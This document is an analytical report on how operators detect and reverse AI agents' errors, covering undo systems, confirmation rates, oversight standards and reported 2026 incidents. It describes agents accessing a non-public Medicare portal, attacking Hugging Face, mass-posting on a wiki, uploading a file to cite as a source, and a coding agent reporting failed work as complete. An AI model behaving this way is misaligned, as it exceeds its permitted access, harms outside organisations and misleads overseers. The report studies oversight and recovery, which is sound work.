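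Drills let an operator measure detection time without waiting for real errors to harm customers, because the organisers know exactly when each planted error began. If staff notice 20 out of 20 planted errors within the time limit, the operator can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for errors of that kind is below about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 5%, at the same confidence level, would take 59 successes in a row. These figures hold only if the staff don't know that a drill is under way and the planted errors resemble real ones. An operator that planted only very large refunds, for example, would learn little about whether staff notice changed e-mail addresses.

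A limit on the worst-case detection time needs no statistics, because a single late detection violates it. But the operator learns of the violation only after the harm, and then has a reason to record that the incident started later than it did. Someone other than the team at fault should therefore determine the start time from the agent's action log.

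## Systems built to undo an agent's actions

Change management limits how many customers a faulty agent reaches, but staff still have to repair the accounts it has already changed. Since 2024, researchers have built systems that record what an agent does and how to reverse it. Many of their methods come from databases, where engineers have long had to clean up after half-finished transactions. The published tests use files, emulated computer systems and simulated services, so it is still unclear how well these methods would work with real payments and customers.

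### Four classes of action

Whether software can reverse an action depends on the kind of action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. The last column of the table applies these classes to customer accounts.

| Class | Definition | Examples from the paper | In a customer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file, querying a database | Looking up an order |
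| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag | Changing a delivery address that nobody has used yet |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an e-mail, booking a ticket | Charging the wrong amount |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | Disclosing a private message |

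In computing, "idempotent" usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an address to "5 Mill Lane" is idempotent in that sense, but it changes the account. An operator who used the term without the paper's definition could therefore class such changes as harmless.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an agent takes a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, someone has to bear a cost, and after an irreversible one the desired result may be impossible to achieve. A better model or planner cannot change this afterwards. The operator can only change the tools, for example by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. The conclusion follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, but it means an operator can assess an agent's tools before the agent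 acts.

The paper measures this with a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that fall into the first two classes. If a refund agent has five tools for looking things up and one each for changing addresses, issuing refunds and sending e-mails, its ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. The ratio counts each tool once, so it would be the same whether the agent issued one refund a day or a thousand.

An action can also move from one class to another over time. A new delivery address is exactly reversible until a parcel leaves for it, and a refund is easy to stop until the bank sends it. The deletion at PocketOS looked irreversible until the host turned out to have kept another copy. An operator would therefore need labels with time limits, such as "reversible for one hour, then compensable".

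### The agent's context and the outside world

An agent works from its context, which is the text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its earlier commands. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the context from the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point because it is only data, but doing so does not reverse a payment.

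Restoring the context alone can cause a new error. If an operator returns an agent to a point just before it issued a refund, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews several systems from 2026 that address this problem. One, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible effects and consults it whenever someone restores the agent. Its developers treat repeated actions as a possible attack, since a customer who found a way to trigger the restore could collect the same refund twice.

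Some rollback tools restore only the agent's own state. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's long-term memory each time the memory changes and lets a user ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier version. If someone had planted a false fact in the memory, going back would stop the agent from acting on it but would not recover refunds the agent had already issued because of it. The paper states this limit and notes that the session rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit does not restore external systems either.

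### How a system prepares for reversal

*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for agents, suggests letting an agent act first and having a person judge the result, because a result is often easier to check than the code that produces it. The person then needs a way to undo a bad result. For actions that can't be undone, the paper proposes "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can access. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to give the agent access to their bank account. GOEX implemented this crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and giving the agent access only to that service.

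The simplest preparation is a snapshot, a copy of the record made before the agent changes it. GOEX does this for files with Git, a version-control tool. A snapshot can restore everything it covers, but it takes up storage, and restoring it also erases any changes other people have made since.

An action log avoids copying everything by storing each action with the information needed to reverse it, such as the old address for an address change. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) use such a log in *STRATUS*, a system whose agents repair faults in cloud services. Each entry contains the state of the affected component before the change, and the system undoes the changes from the latest to the earliest. The log is safest if the system writes each entry before acting. Otherwise, if the system crashed after paying a refund but before logging it, there would be no record of the refund.

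GOEX can also have a language model write the command that reverses an action. It tests the command on a small mock database, which the model also writes, and records whether the reversal worked. GOEX's developers concede that this gives no guarantee, and aim only for the model to be "wrong at most once". The mock database might also lack the unusual case that makes the command fail. Developers who use GOEX can instead supply tested pairs of actions and reversals, which seems the better choice for anything involving money.

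A saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987, extends the idea to a task with several steps. Each step takes effect separately and has its own compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM has a language model write these actions when it plans the task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may invent a compensation that does not work.

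A saga starts its compensating actions only when a step returns an error. A refund to the wrong customer completes without one, so someone would have to notice the mistake and then start the compensation by hand.

Designers also disagree about whether a compensation needs its own permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats each compensation as a new action that needs separate permission. Automatic permission is faster and works well for cancelling a refund that is still pending. Once the customer has the money, however, compensating means taking it back, which would be a new error if the refund was correct, so a separate approval is probably worth the wait.

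Delayed commitment postpones an action's effect. GOEX can hold a database change open until the user confirms or cancels it. If the user cancels, the database guarantees the reversal, but other users may have to wait for the first change to finish, so this works better for a pause of seconds than one of days. For payments and e-mails, the agent can place a request in an outbox, a queue from which another program sends it later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one design in which a separate service first rejects out-of-date requests. The outbox also ensures that repeating a request after a crash has no further effect.

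*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a joint checkpoint of the agent's context and any file changes each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short summary of what went wrong. The software restores the files and context from that checkpoint, then adds the summary so that the agent does not repeat the mistake. AgentRewind takes the results of earlier commands from a log instead of rerunning them, so it does not send any messages twice. According to the paper, it cannot undo calls to external services.

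All of these methods become harder to use when several people or agents change the same records. STRATUS avoids the problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time. An account operator cannot lock customers out of their accounts for long, so its software would have to check each entry before restoring it. For example, if the customer has already corrected an address, restoring the old one would create a new mistake.

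### Reversing an address change, a refund and an e-mail

Suppose Ana tells an online shop that she has moved and is owed $80 for a return. The agent opens Ben's account by mistake. It replaces his address with Ana's, sends $80 to his card and e-mails him to confirm both changes. A saga would reverse the steps in this order:

| Order | Original action | Reversal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
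| 1 | E-mail to Ben | Send him a correction | Ben has seen Ana's new address |
| 2 | $80 refund | Cancel it if it is still pending, or else try to recover the money | The shop may lose $80 |
| 3 | Change of address | Restore Ben's old address if the record still shows Ana's | A parcel may already have gone to Ana |

Undoing steps in reverse order protects tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. These three steps do not depend on each other. With a strict reverse order, Ben's address stays wrong while staff pursue the $80, and the correction goes out before anyone knows whether they will recover the money. The shop would do better to restore the address first, then deal with the refund, and write to Ben last.

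Even after a perfect reversal, Ana would still need her refund and her change of address, and someone should tell her that a stranger has seen where she lives. The agent never opened her account, so its log of changed accounts would not list it. The operator also has to correct the agent's context, or the agent may continue to work in Ben's account when Ana writes again.

If the refund and the e-mail had waited in an outbox for an hour and someone had noticed the mistake in that time, staff could have deleted both and restored the address. The mistake would then have had no lasting effect unless a parcel had already left. The delay helps only if it is longer than the detection time.

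### What the tests measured

| Test | Setting | Without undo | With undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 13 faults in emulated cloud systems | 23% solved | 69% solved |
| AgentRewind, its developers' benchmark | 82 software assignments | 62% completed | 88% completed |
| AgentRewind, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | An existing benchmark of command-line tasks | 79% completed | 83% completed |
| AgentRewind, stuck runs | 50 runs that had already failed | 8% recovered | 30% recovered |
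| Revision Absorber | Simulated tools, with a user who changes the request midway | Quality 2.8 out of 5 | Quality 3.1 out of 5 |

STRATUS makes its repairs in batches of up to 20 commands. Before each batch, it calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines. If the score is higher afterwards, or the system has crashed, STRATUS undoes the whole batch and tries something else. With OpenAI's GPT-4o model, it solved 9 of the 13 problems. When Chen and colleagues let it retry without undoing its failed attempts, it solved 3, and with no retries it solved 2. Failed repairs seem to have made the next attempt harder, though the sample is small.

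A second set of 18 cloud problems provides weaker evidence. STRATUS solved nine, but in eight problems it took advantage of a quirk of the test, in which restarting a component made the fault disappear. According to the paper, restarting may not fix real faults.

The severity score would also miss a wrong refund, which raises no alert and breaks no machine. STRATUS's safety proof covers only the system's state between batches. In one of the paper's examples, the severity score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. In a customer account, a payment might go out before the undo.

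Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each assignment had 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. In effect, the testers supplied the detection that the operator of an account agent would have to provide.

Rewinding cut failures by about two-thirds on the developers' own benchmark, but by only about a fifth on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The larger figure may partly reflect the choice of tasks, since the developers designed long assignments in which one step could spoil another. Gains were also greater on tasks that took longer without rewinding.

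In tests with parts of AgentRewind removed, the success rate fell to 44% when the system restored the agent's context but not the files, below the 62% of an agent that never rolled back. When it restored the files but not the context, the rate was 66%. An operator might therefore do more harm than good by resetting an agent's conversation while leaving its changes in place.

In one assignment, an agent running on the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy program. It used a wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files with valid ones. Without rewind, it later created new damaged files, which the program correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals. Restarting recovered the originals but lost the finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With rewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished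 the task. An account agent that had lost a customer's old address could make a similar mistake by filling in a plausible one.

Zhai and colleagues studied users' changes of mind rather than mistakes. Their Revision Absorber looks for the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, then reverses that action and everything after it. They tested this and four other methods in 144 trials each with DeepSeek-V3, and a separate language model graded the results from 1 to 5. The Absorber scored 3.07, close to the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, but it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41. An agent given the final request from the start scored 3.79, so reversal only partly made up for the change in the request.

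The trials in which the user cancelled part of the request come closest to undoing a wrong action. In those trials, the Absorber scored 2.94, barely better than the 2.80 for carrying on without reversing anything, while an agent that knew of the cancellation in advance scored 4.94. The trials used simulated tools, and the paper leaves tests on live services to future work.

STRATUS was tested on emulated systems and AgentRewind on files, so neither test required anyone to recover money or retract a message. GOEX can connect to real services such as Slack, but its paper reports no success rates. This fits the survey by Ding and colleagues, who call rollback "the rarest capability" and find that research focuses more on storing and retrieving agents' information than on governing or recovering it. They argue that each external effect should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised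 it. For example, if a false entry in an agent's memory had led to 200 refunds, the operator could then find all of them.

### Whether the agent should repair its own mistakes

Vanlightly doubts that an agent should attempt a repair when it is wrong about the state of the world. In his example, a coding agent misread the result of its own command, lost a user's files and then reported that stage of the work as complete. Any repair it attempted would have started from the same misreading. He recommends keeping recovery outside the agent, using logs written before each action, older versions of the data and backups that the agent cannot change.

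STRATUS largely follows this advice. Its "Undo Agent" restores the recorded states in reverse order, without making judgements of its own. The system also refuses any action it cannot reverse, or replaces it with a safer one, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. An account operator could make similar substitutions, such as closing accounts temporarily before deleting them. But the operator could not refuse every action that lacks an exact inverse, because the agent would then be unable to send e-mails or issue refunds.

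AgentRewind gives the agent more control by letting it decide when to go back and how far. Its good results don't necessarily count against Vanlightly, because the agent decided only after an outside program had reported that its work was wrong, and separate software restored the files. Without that report, an agent that judged its work successful would have had no reason to go back.

*ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to catch such cases with scheduled reviews. Even if the agent has not asked for help, a reviewer examines its work for signs such as repeated actions or steps that had no effect. The agent can request a rollback but cannot carry one out on its own. Across three benchmarks, the system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. The reviewer is also a language model and reads the agent's own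 history, so it could accept the same false belief. Checking the account or payment record directly would be more independent.

A recovery system outside the agent still needs a way to choose which actions to reverse. A fixed program can undo the last ten changes, but it cannot determine that only the fourth was wrong. Chen and colleagues are exploring whether a language model could make that choice, but this would bring back some of the risk that Vanlightly describes. For customer accounts, staff could instead use purchase records to choose which changes to undo, and fixed software could then undo them.

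*POLAR* criticizes systems such as SagaLLM and STRATUS for a different reason, that nobody can inspect the recovery path until it has run. It proposes working out how to reverse an action before taking it. An operator that did this for refunds would learn in advance which ones it could not recover.

### Commercial rewind products

Rubrik's *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025) announces Agent Rewind, a product separate from the research system with almost the same name. Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, says the product records every action an agent takes, traces each one to the instruction that prompted it, and lets a user return the affected data to a recent recovery point. The company also promises compatibility with agent platforms from Salesforce, Microsoft and Amazon. When Rubrik announced the product in August 2025, customers could only join a waiting list.

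Rubrik's announcement gives no success rates or restoration times and cites no independent test. Rubrik also misdescribes the Replit case, one of its main examples, by writing that nobody discovered the damage until it was too late. Lemkin noticed the deletion the same day and recovered his data with Replit's own rollback.

In another example from Rubrik, an agent updating a sales record accidentally breaks the link between a deal and the customer's account, and no alert appears. A log of every action would help staff trace the change, but the product would still depend on them to notice the missing link first.

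## What AI developers report about noticing and reversing their agents' actions

AI developers publish safety test results when they release an agent, and since the summer of 2026 they have published more reports on what their agents have done wrong. The tests mostly measure how well a safeguard prevents mistakes and include little about how long a mistake would last, but several incidents in 2026 made public how long some mistakes lasted.

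### Mistakes in OpenAI's tests

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks such as shopping and managing e-mail. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. OpenAI judged that a person could undo eight of them within a few minutes and described the other five as partly irreversible or possibly severe. In those five cases, the agent sent an e-mail to the wrong person, twice removed labels from e-mails in bulk, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and ordered the wrong food.

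Three of those five mistakes might have been reversible with better records or a quicker check. Software could have restored the labels if it had kept a list of which messages had them, and the user could have corrected the reminder before the dose was due. OpenAI does not say whether anyone carried out the eight easy reversals, so "within a few minutes" may be an estimate.

With only 100 tasks, the true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. Operator's original model is also long out of date, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents. The method is still useful, because a plain count of 13 mistakes would have treated an easily returned purchase the same as a misdirected e-mail.

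### How much a confirmation step helps

OpenAI's main safeguard against mistakes is to have the agent ask the user before it completes a purchase, sends an e-mail or does anything else that affects the outside world. OpenAI reports that these confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, on average.

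The two figures are consistent if users who are asked almost always spot the mistake, but OpenAI does not explain how it arrived at the 90%. The benefit depends on both steps:

mistakes that get through = 1 − (share of risky actions confirmed × share of mistakes the user notices when asked)

If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time and users notice every mistake they are asked about, 8% of mistakes get through. If users notice only 80% of those mistakes, 26% get through. If they click "yes" without reading half the time but notice every mistake when they do read, 54% get through.

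OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which can also run code and connect to other apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an overall confirmation rate of 91.0%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was higher for critical actions, at 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100.0% for financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions. OpenAI does not give the number of trials behind these percentages. It also ran eight manual tests for accidental disclosure of sensitive data, and the agent passed all of them. Eight passes show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 31%.

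The agent was supposed to refuse some high-stakes requests altogether, including transfers between financial accounts. In testing, it refused 89% of them, compared with 98% for a later version of Operator. A confirmation might still have stopped some of the requests it didn't refuse.

Asking the user to confirm an action suits a personal assistant because the user usually owns the account, but a customer-service agent may be talking to someone who doesn't. If Meta's recovery tool had asked the person in the chat to confirm the new e-mail address, the thief would have confirmed it.

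OpenAI also relies on users to notice mistakes while the agent works. In "watch mode", the agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as e-mail services, if the user leaves the page. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the independent AI Agent Index, notes that users can see what the agent has done and stop it at any time. OpenAI warns on its help page that the agent can change account settings and that its safeguards do not remove all risk. A user who is watching may stop a wrong purchase in seconds, but OpenAI has not reported testing how quickly users do so.

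Neither system card gives a time limit for noticing or correcting a mistake in a user's account. The nearest figure is for a monitor that detects prompt injections. After testers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the share it caught from 79% to 99% in one day. That improvement would not repair an account that an earlier attack had changed. The ChatGPT agent card also describes a "rapid remediation protocol" for weaknesses found after release, but the protocol has no deadline, and OpenAI designed it mainly to stop people from obtaining help with biological weapons.

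### How Anthropic estimated irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents in real use do something irreversible. Researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software running on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single command, such as reading a file or sending a message. Claude classified each call in its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

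That percentage is probably far too low for an agent that handles customer accounts. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files many times in one task, with each counted as a separate call. Customer service made up at most a few percent. A refund agent might make five calls to settle a case: find the order, read the policy, check the payment, send the refund and e-mail the customer. Anthropic gives e-mailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so at least 20% of this agent's calls would be irreversible, and every case would include at least one such call.

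The figure also depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues class sending an e-mail as compensable, so an operator using their categories would get a lower figure from the same data.

Claude's judgements are difficult to check because Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data, for privacy reasons, though they compared the classifications with internal data where possible. They found that Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none, so the figures for human oversight are upper bounds. Claude also could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a simulation. Reversibility is also hard to judge because the answer may lie outside the text Claude can see, as it did at PocketOS.

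Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into one continuous task. It could therefore count actions that looked irreversible, but could not tell how many were wrong, how long they went unnoticed or whether anyone repaired them.

The study did measure how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in. It argues that requiring human approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people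 can monitor an agent and intervene.

This is a reasonable objection to blanket approval, because people easily approve things they have not read. But an operator that gives up approvals for this reason should be able to show how quickly its staff step in, which depends partly on detection time. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check because developers can test it. Refunds are harder to check. Some actions are also too fast to interrupt, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

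### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending as part of an evaluation. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of this in September. The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament, and gives dates in Australian time.

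| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opened the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
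| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident | 92 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the access on 18 June to OpenAI's e-mailed notice on 10 September. The first is a US date and the second an Australian one, so the actual interval was just under 83 days.

OpenAI's detection time was therefore up to 54 days, longer than Meta's 44 days in the Instagram case. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling the agency. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay but not the second, which came from a decision to finish investigating before giving notice.

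OpenAI found the access while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The evidence had been in its records since June, and without the July attack OpenAI might have taken much longer to look. Services Australia might never have noticed the access. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it.

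Agency staff saw OpenAI's notice about 36 hours after it arrived, because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They needed four more days to confirm the problem and take the portal offline. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline around 17 August, four weeks earlier. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or of deleted data, so there may have been little to restore, but anyone else who found the weakness could have used it until the portal went offline.

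"Our response here was not good enough," Kwon told the hearing, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected, and had learned that it was better to give partial information early.

### Who found out first in other incidents

In the Hugging Face incident, the victim knew something was wrong at least four days before the developer did. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that relied only on its own monitoring would have missed the earlier signal, so it also needs a way for outsiders to report an agent and reach someone who can stop it.

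Outsiders also revealed a third case. OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leadership had reportedly known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had treated the posts as a research finding and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, because only the attack had security consequences for another organisation.

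Anthropic has had similar incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest breach three to four months after it happened. These dates alone do not show when Anthropic found the breaches or when it told the organisations.

A delay can also be hard to work out when a company publishes a report. On 16 September, OpenAI released six reports on behaviour that it said it had observed in the previous six months. One concerned an agent that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If both dates are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice. But "six months" may have been approximate, in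 which case OpenAI could have noticed at once and not disclosed the incident for most of a year.

### What the companies promised

OpenAI published the six reports and a new reporting procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can report a suspected case, and safety staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish it. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*), partly because it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

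Under this procedure, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, so the most serious incidents have no deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. The Medicare access probably would have been one too, since the category is meant particularly for cases that involve third parties.

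These limits apply to publication, so OpenAI could meet them however long it took to discover an incident. They also do not require OpenAI to tell the affected organisation before the public. OpenAI's separate *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws it finds in other organisations' software, and there too OpenAI declines to commit to strict publication timelines. Some flexibility is sensible because publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it can help attackers, but that risk does not justify delaying a private warning to the owner.

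At the October hearing, Kwon said OpenAI now notifies the relevant parties immediately and gives them regular updates. He said it would also add monitoring during training and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age reports that this review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

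With immediate notice, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI about four weeks earlier, but still 54 days after the access. The extra monitoring might shorten that delay, but Kwon gave no estimate.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow development. One step he proposed was to have outside evaluators work inside the companies. The news agency ANI (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this step and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Of all these promises, this one comes closest to an outside check. Evaluators with access to training logs could, for example, plant an unauthorised action in a test run and time how long the company took to find it, though neither company has promised to allow this.

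None of these commitments sets a maximum detection time or requires a tested reversal. They mainly cover what a company will do once it knows about an incident. Companies made them in response to agents intruding on other organisations' systems during development, so they contain little about mistakes an agent might make that affect a paying customer, such as issuing a wrong refund or changing an address.

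### The developers' reasons and the replies

Anthropic gives one practical reason why developers cannot easily promise to detect every mistake. It sees the commands its customers' agents send to Claude but has limited knowledge of the systems around them. A person may later review the actions of an agent that appears to act alone, and an apparent payment may be only a test. Anthropic also does not know what customers bought from a shop that runs a refund agent, though the shop does.

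This is a good reason to make the shop responsible for meeting the detection limit for refunds. It does not explain the delays of 2026, because the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents and the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July all arose in the developers' own training or evaluations, where the developer chose the task, ran the agent and kept the records. The number of records is a better excuse. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare access, too many to read by hand. But that number is also a reason to run automatic checks while the agents work instead of reviewing the records months later.

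A shop also depends on the developer to help detect and reverse some faults. If an updated model begins to misread refund policies, each shop may see only a few odd cases, while the developer could notice the pattern across hundreds of customers. The developer could reasonably promise to warn them all within a fixed time of confirming such a fault and to keep the previous model version available for rollback.

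OpenAI's other explanation is that the industry has no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment. The Next Web replies that OpenAI had already signed one, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. It may not cover every kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI now wants to report, and it is debatable whether the Medicare access would have counted as serious. Still, OpenAI could have copied the code's short deadline and defined starting point.

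Both companies told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to give notice. In November, the government said it would introduce such a duty in legislation planned for 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. If the duty begins only when a company becomes aware of a breach, it would have covered only the last 29 days of OpenAI's delay, not the first 54.

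## Standards and official guidance for agents

Australia's planned duty to report would apply to a company only once it knew of a breach. Companies that run agents already have several other documents to follow, most of them voluntary. This section examines whether each one gives a figure for detection time, whether it requires operators to be able to stop the agent and reverse its effects on accounts, and whether it requires them to rehearse the recovery, and if so, how often and with what evidence.

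### The documents and their answers

The most detailed government guidance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA published the first version in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for companies that build their own agents and for those that buy them. It consists of recommendations, many of them things that organisations "should consider".

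The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm, has a private standard for agents called AIUC-1. When a company applies for certification, accredited outside auditors examine its controls and AIUC tests the agent. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

In 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, asked for comments on draft practices for financial firms that use AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted on the closing date of 22 July, describes the draft as a "menu of practices" and proposes several additions.

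The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that only issued refunds or reset passwords would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act is useful here mainly as an example of how lawmakers word such duties.

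| Document | Number for detection time? | Must the agent be stoppable? | Must effects on accounts be reversible? | Must recovery be rehearsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework | No, but it recommends real-time monitoring | Recommended | No, but irreversible actions should need human approval | No, only tests of the agent and its controls |
| AIUC-1 | None in the controls that AIUC cites | Optional control | Failure plans include "remediation" | Outside tests of tool calls every 3 months, which need not cover recovery |
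| FSB draft, as AIUC describes it | None mentioned | Kill switches | "Rollback where available" | Repeated testing, with no recovery drill mentioned |
| AIUC's proposals to the FSB | No limit, but firms would record detection time | Yes, with a test that it works | No, but firms could measure the time to reverse errors | Yes, at unspecified intervals |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, only a deadline for reporting | Yes | Staff must be able to "reverse the output" | No |

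Most of the documents cover stopping the agent, but none limits how long an error may go unnoticed. Regulators can set such limits. European trading rules, for example, require an alert within five seconds.

### Who can stop the agent

IMDA recommends "mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline" when they malfunction. A serious alert might halt the agent until someone has reviewed it, while a minor one could wait for a scheduled check. The framework also recommends that an agent refuse to act if it cannot reach the people who should approve its actions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes a companion report on agents, which sets out ten principles. One is "interruptibility", but none is named after reversal or recovery.

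Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a "safe state". The operator of an account agent would have to decide what counts as a safe state. If the agent is stopped after it has accepted 40 refunds but before it has sent them, the operator could hold all 40 for review or let them go out. Holding them prevents further wrong payments but delays the correct ones.

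AIUC-1, by contrast, lists intervention mechanisms (control C009) as optional. The unofficial site Open Cybersecurity describes C009 as pause, stop and redirect controls for the end user. These controls would let an honest customer halt a wrong refund, but they would not have stopped the Instagram takeovers, because the person in the chat was the thief. The operator's staff need a separate control that stops the agent for everyone.

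In its proposals to the FSB, AIUC recommends that staff be able to "pause, constrain, revoke, or transition the system to a safe state" and that the firm test whether this works. A company with an AIUC-1 certificate may well have such a control, perhaps as part of its failure plans, but a customer should ask to see it.

None of these documents requires the operator to time the stop, so an operator could satisfy all the wording above with a stop control that takes far longer to work than anyone expects. In June 2025, Google's engineers needed half an hour to prepare and distribute an off switch they had built in advance.

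### Whether rollback means the agent or the account

AIUC's summary of the FSB draft lists "rollback where available" between version control and repeated testing, so "rollback" probably means returning the AI system to an earlier version. On that reading, a bank could follow the practice by restoring an earlier version of its agent without reversing the wrong refunds the agent had issued. The words "where available" also allow systems that have no rollback at all.

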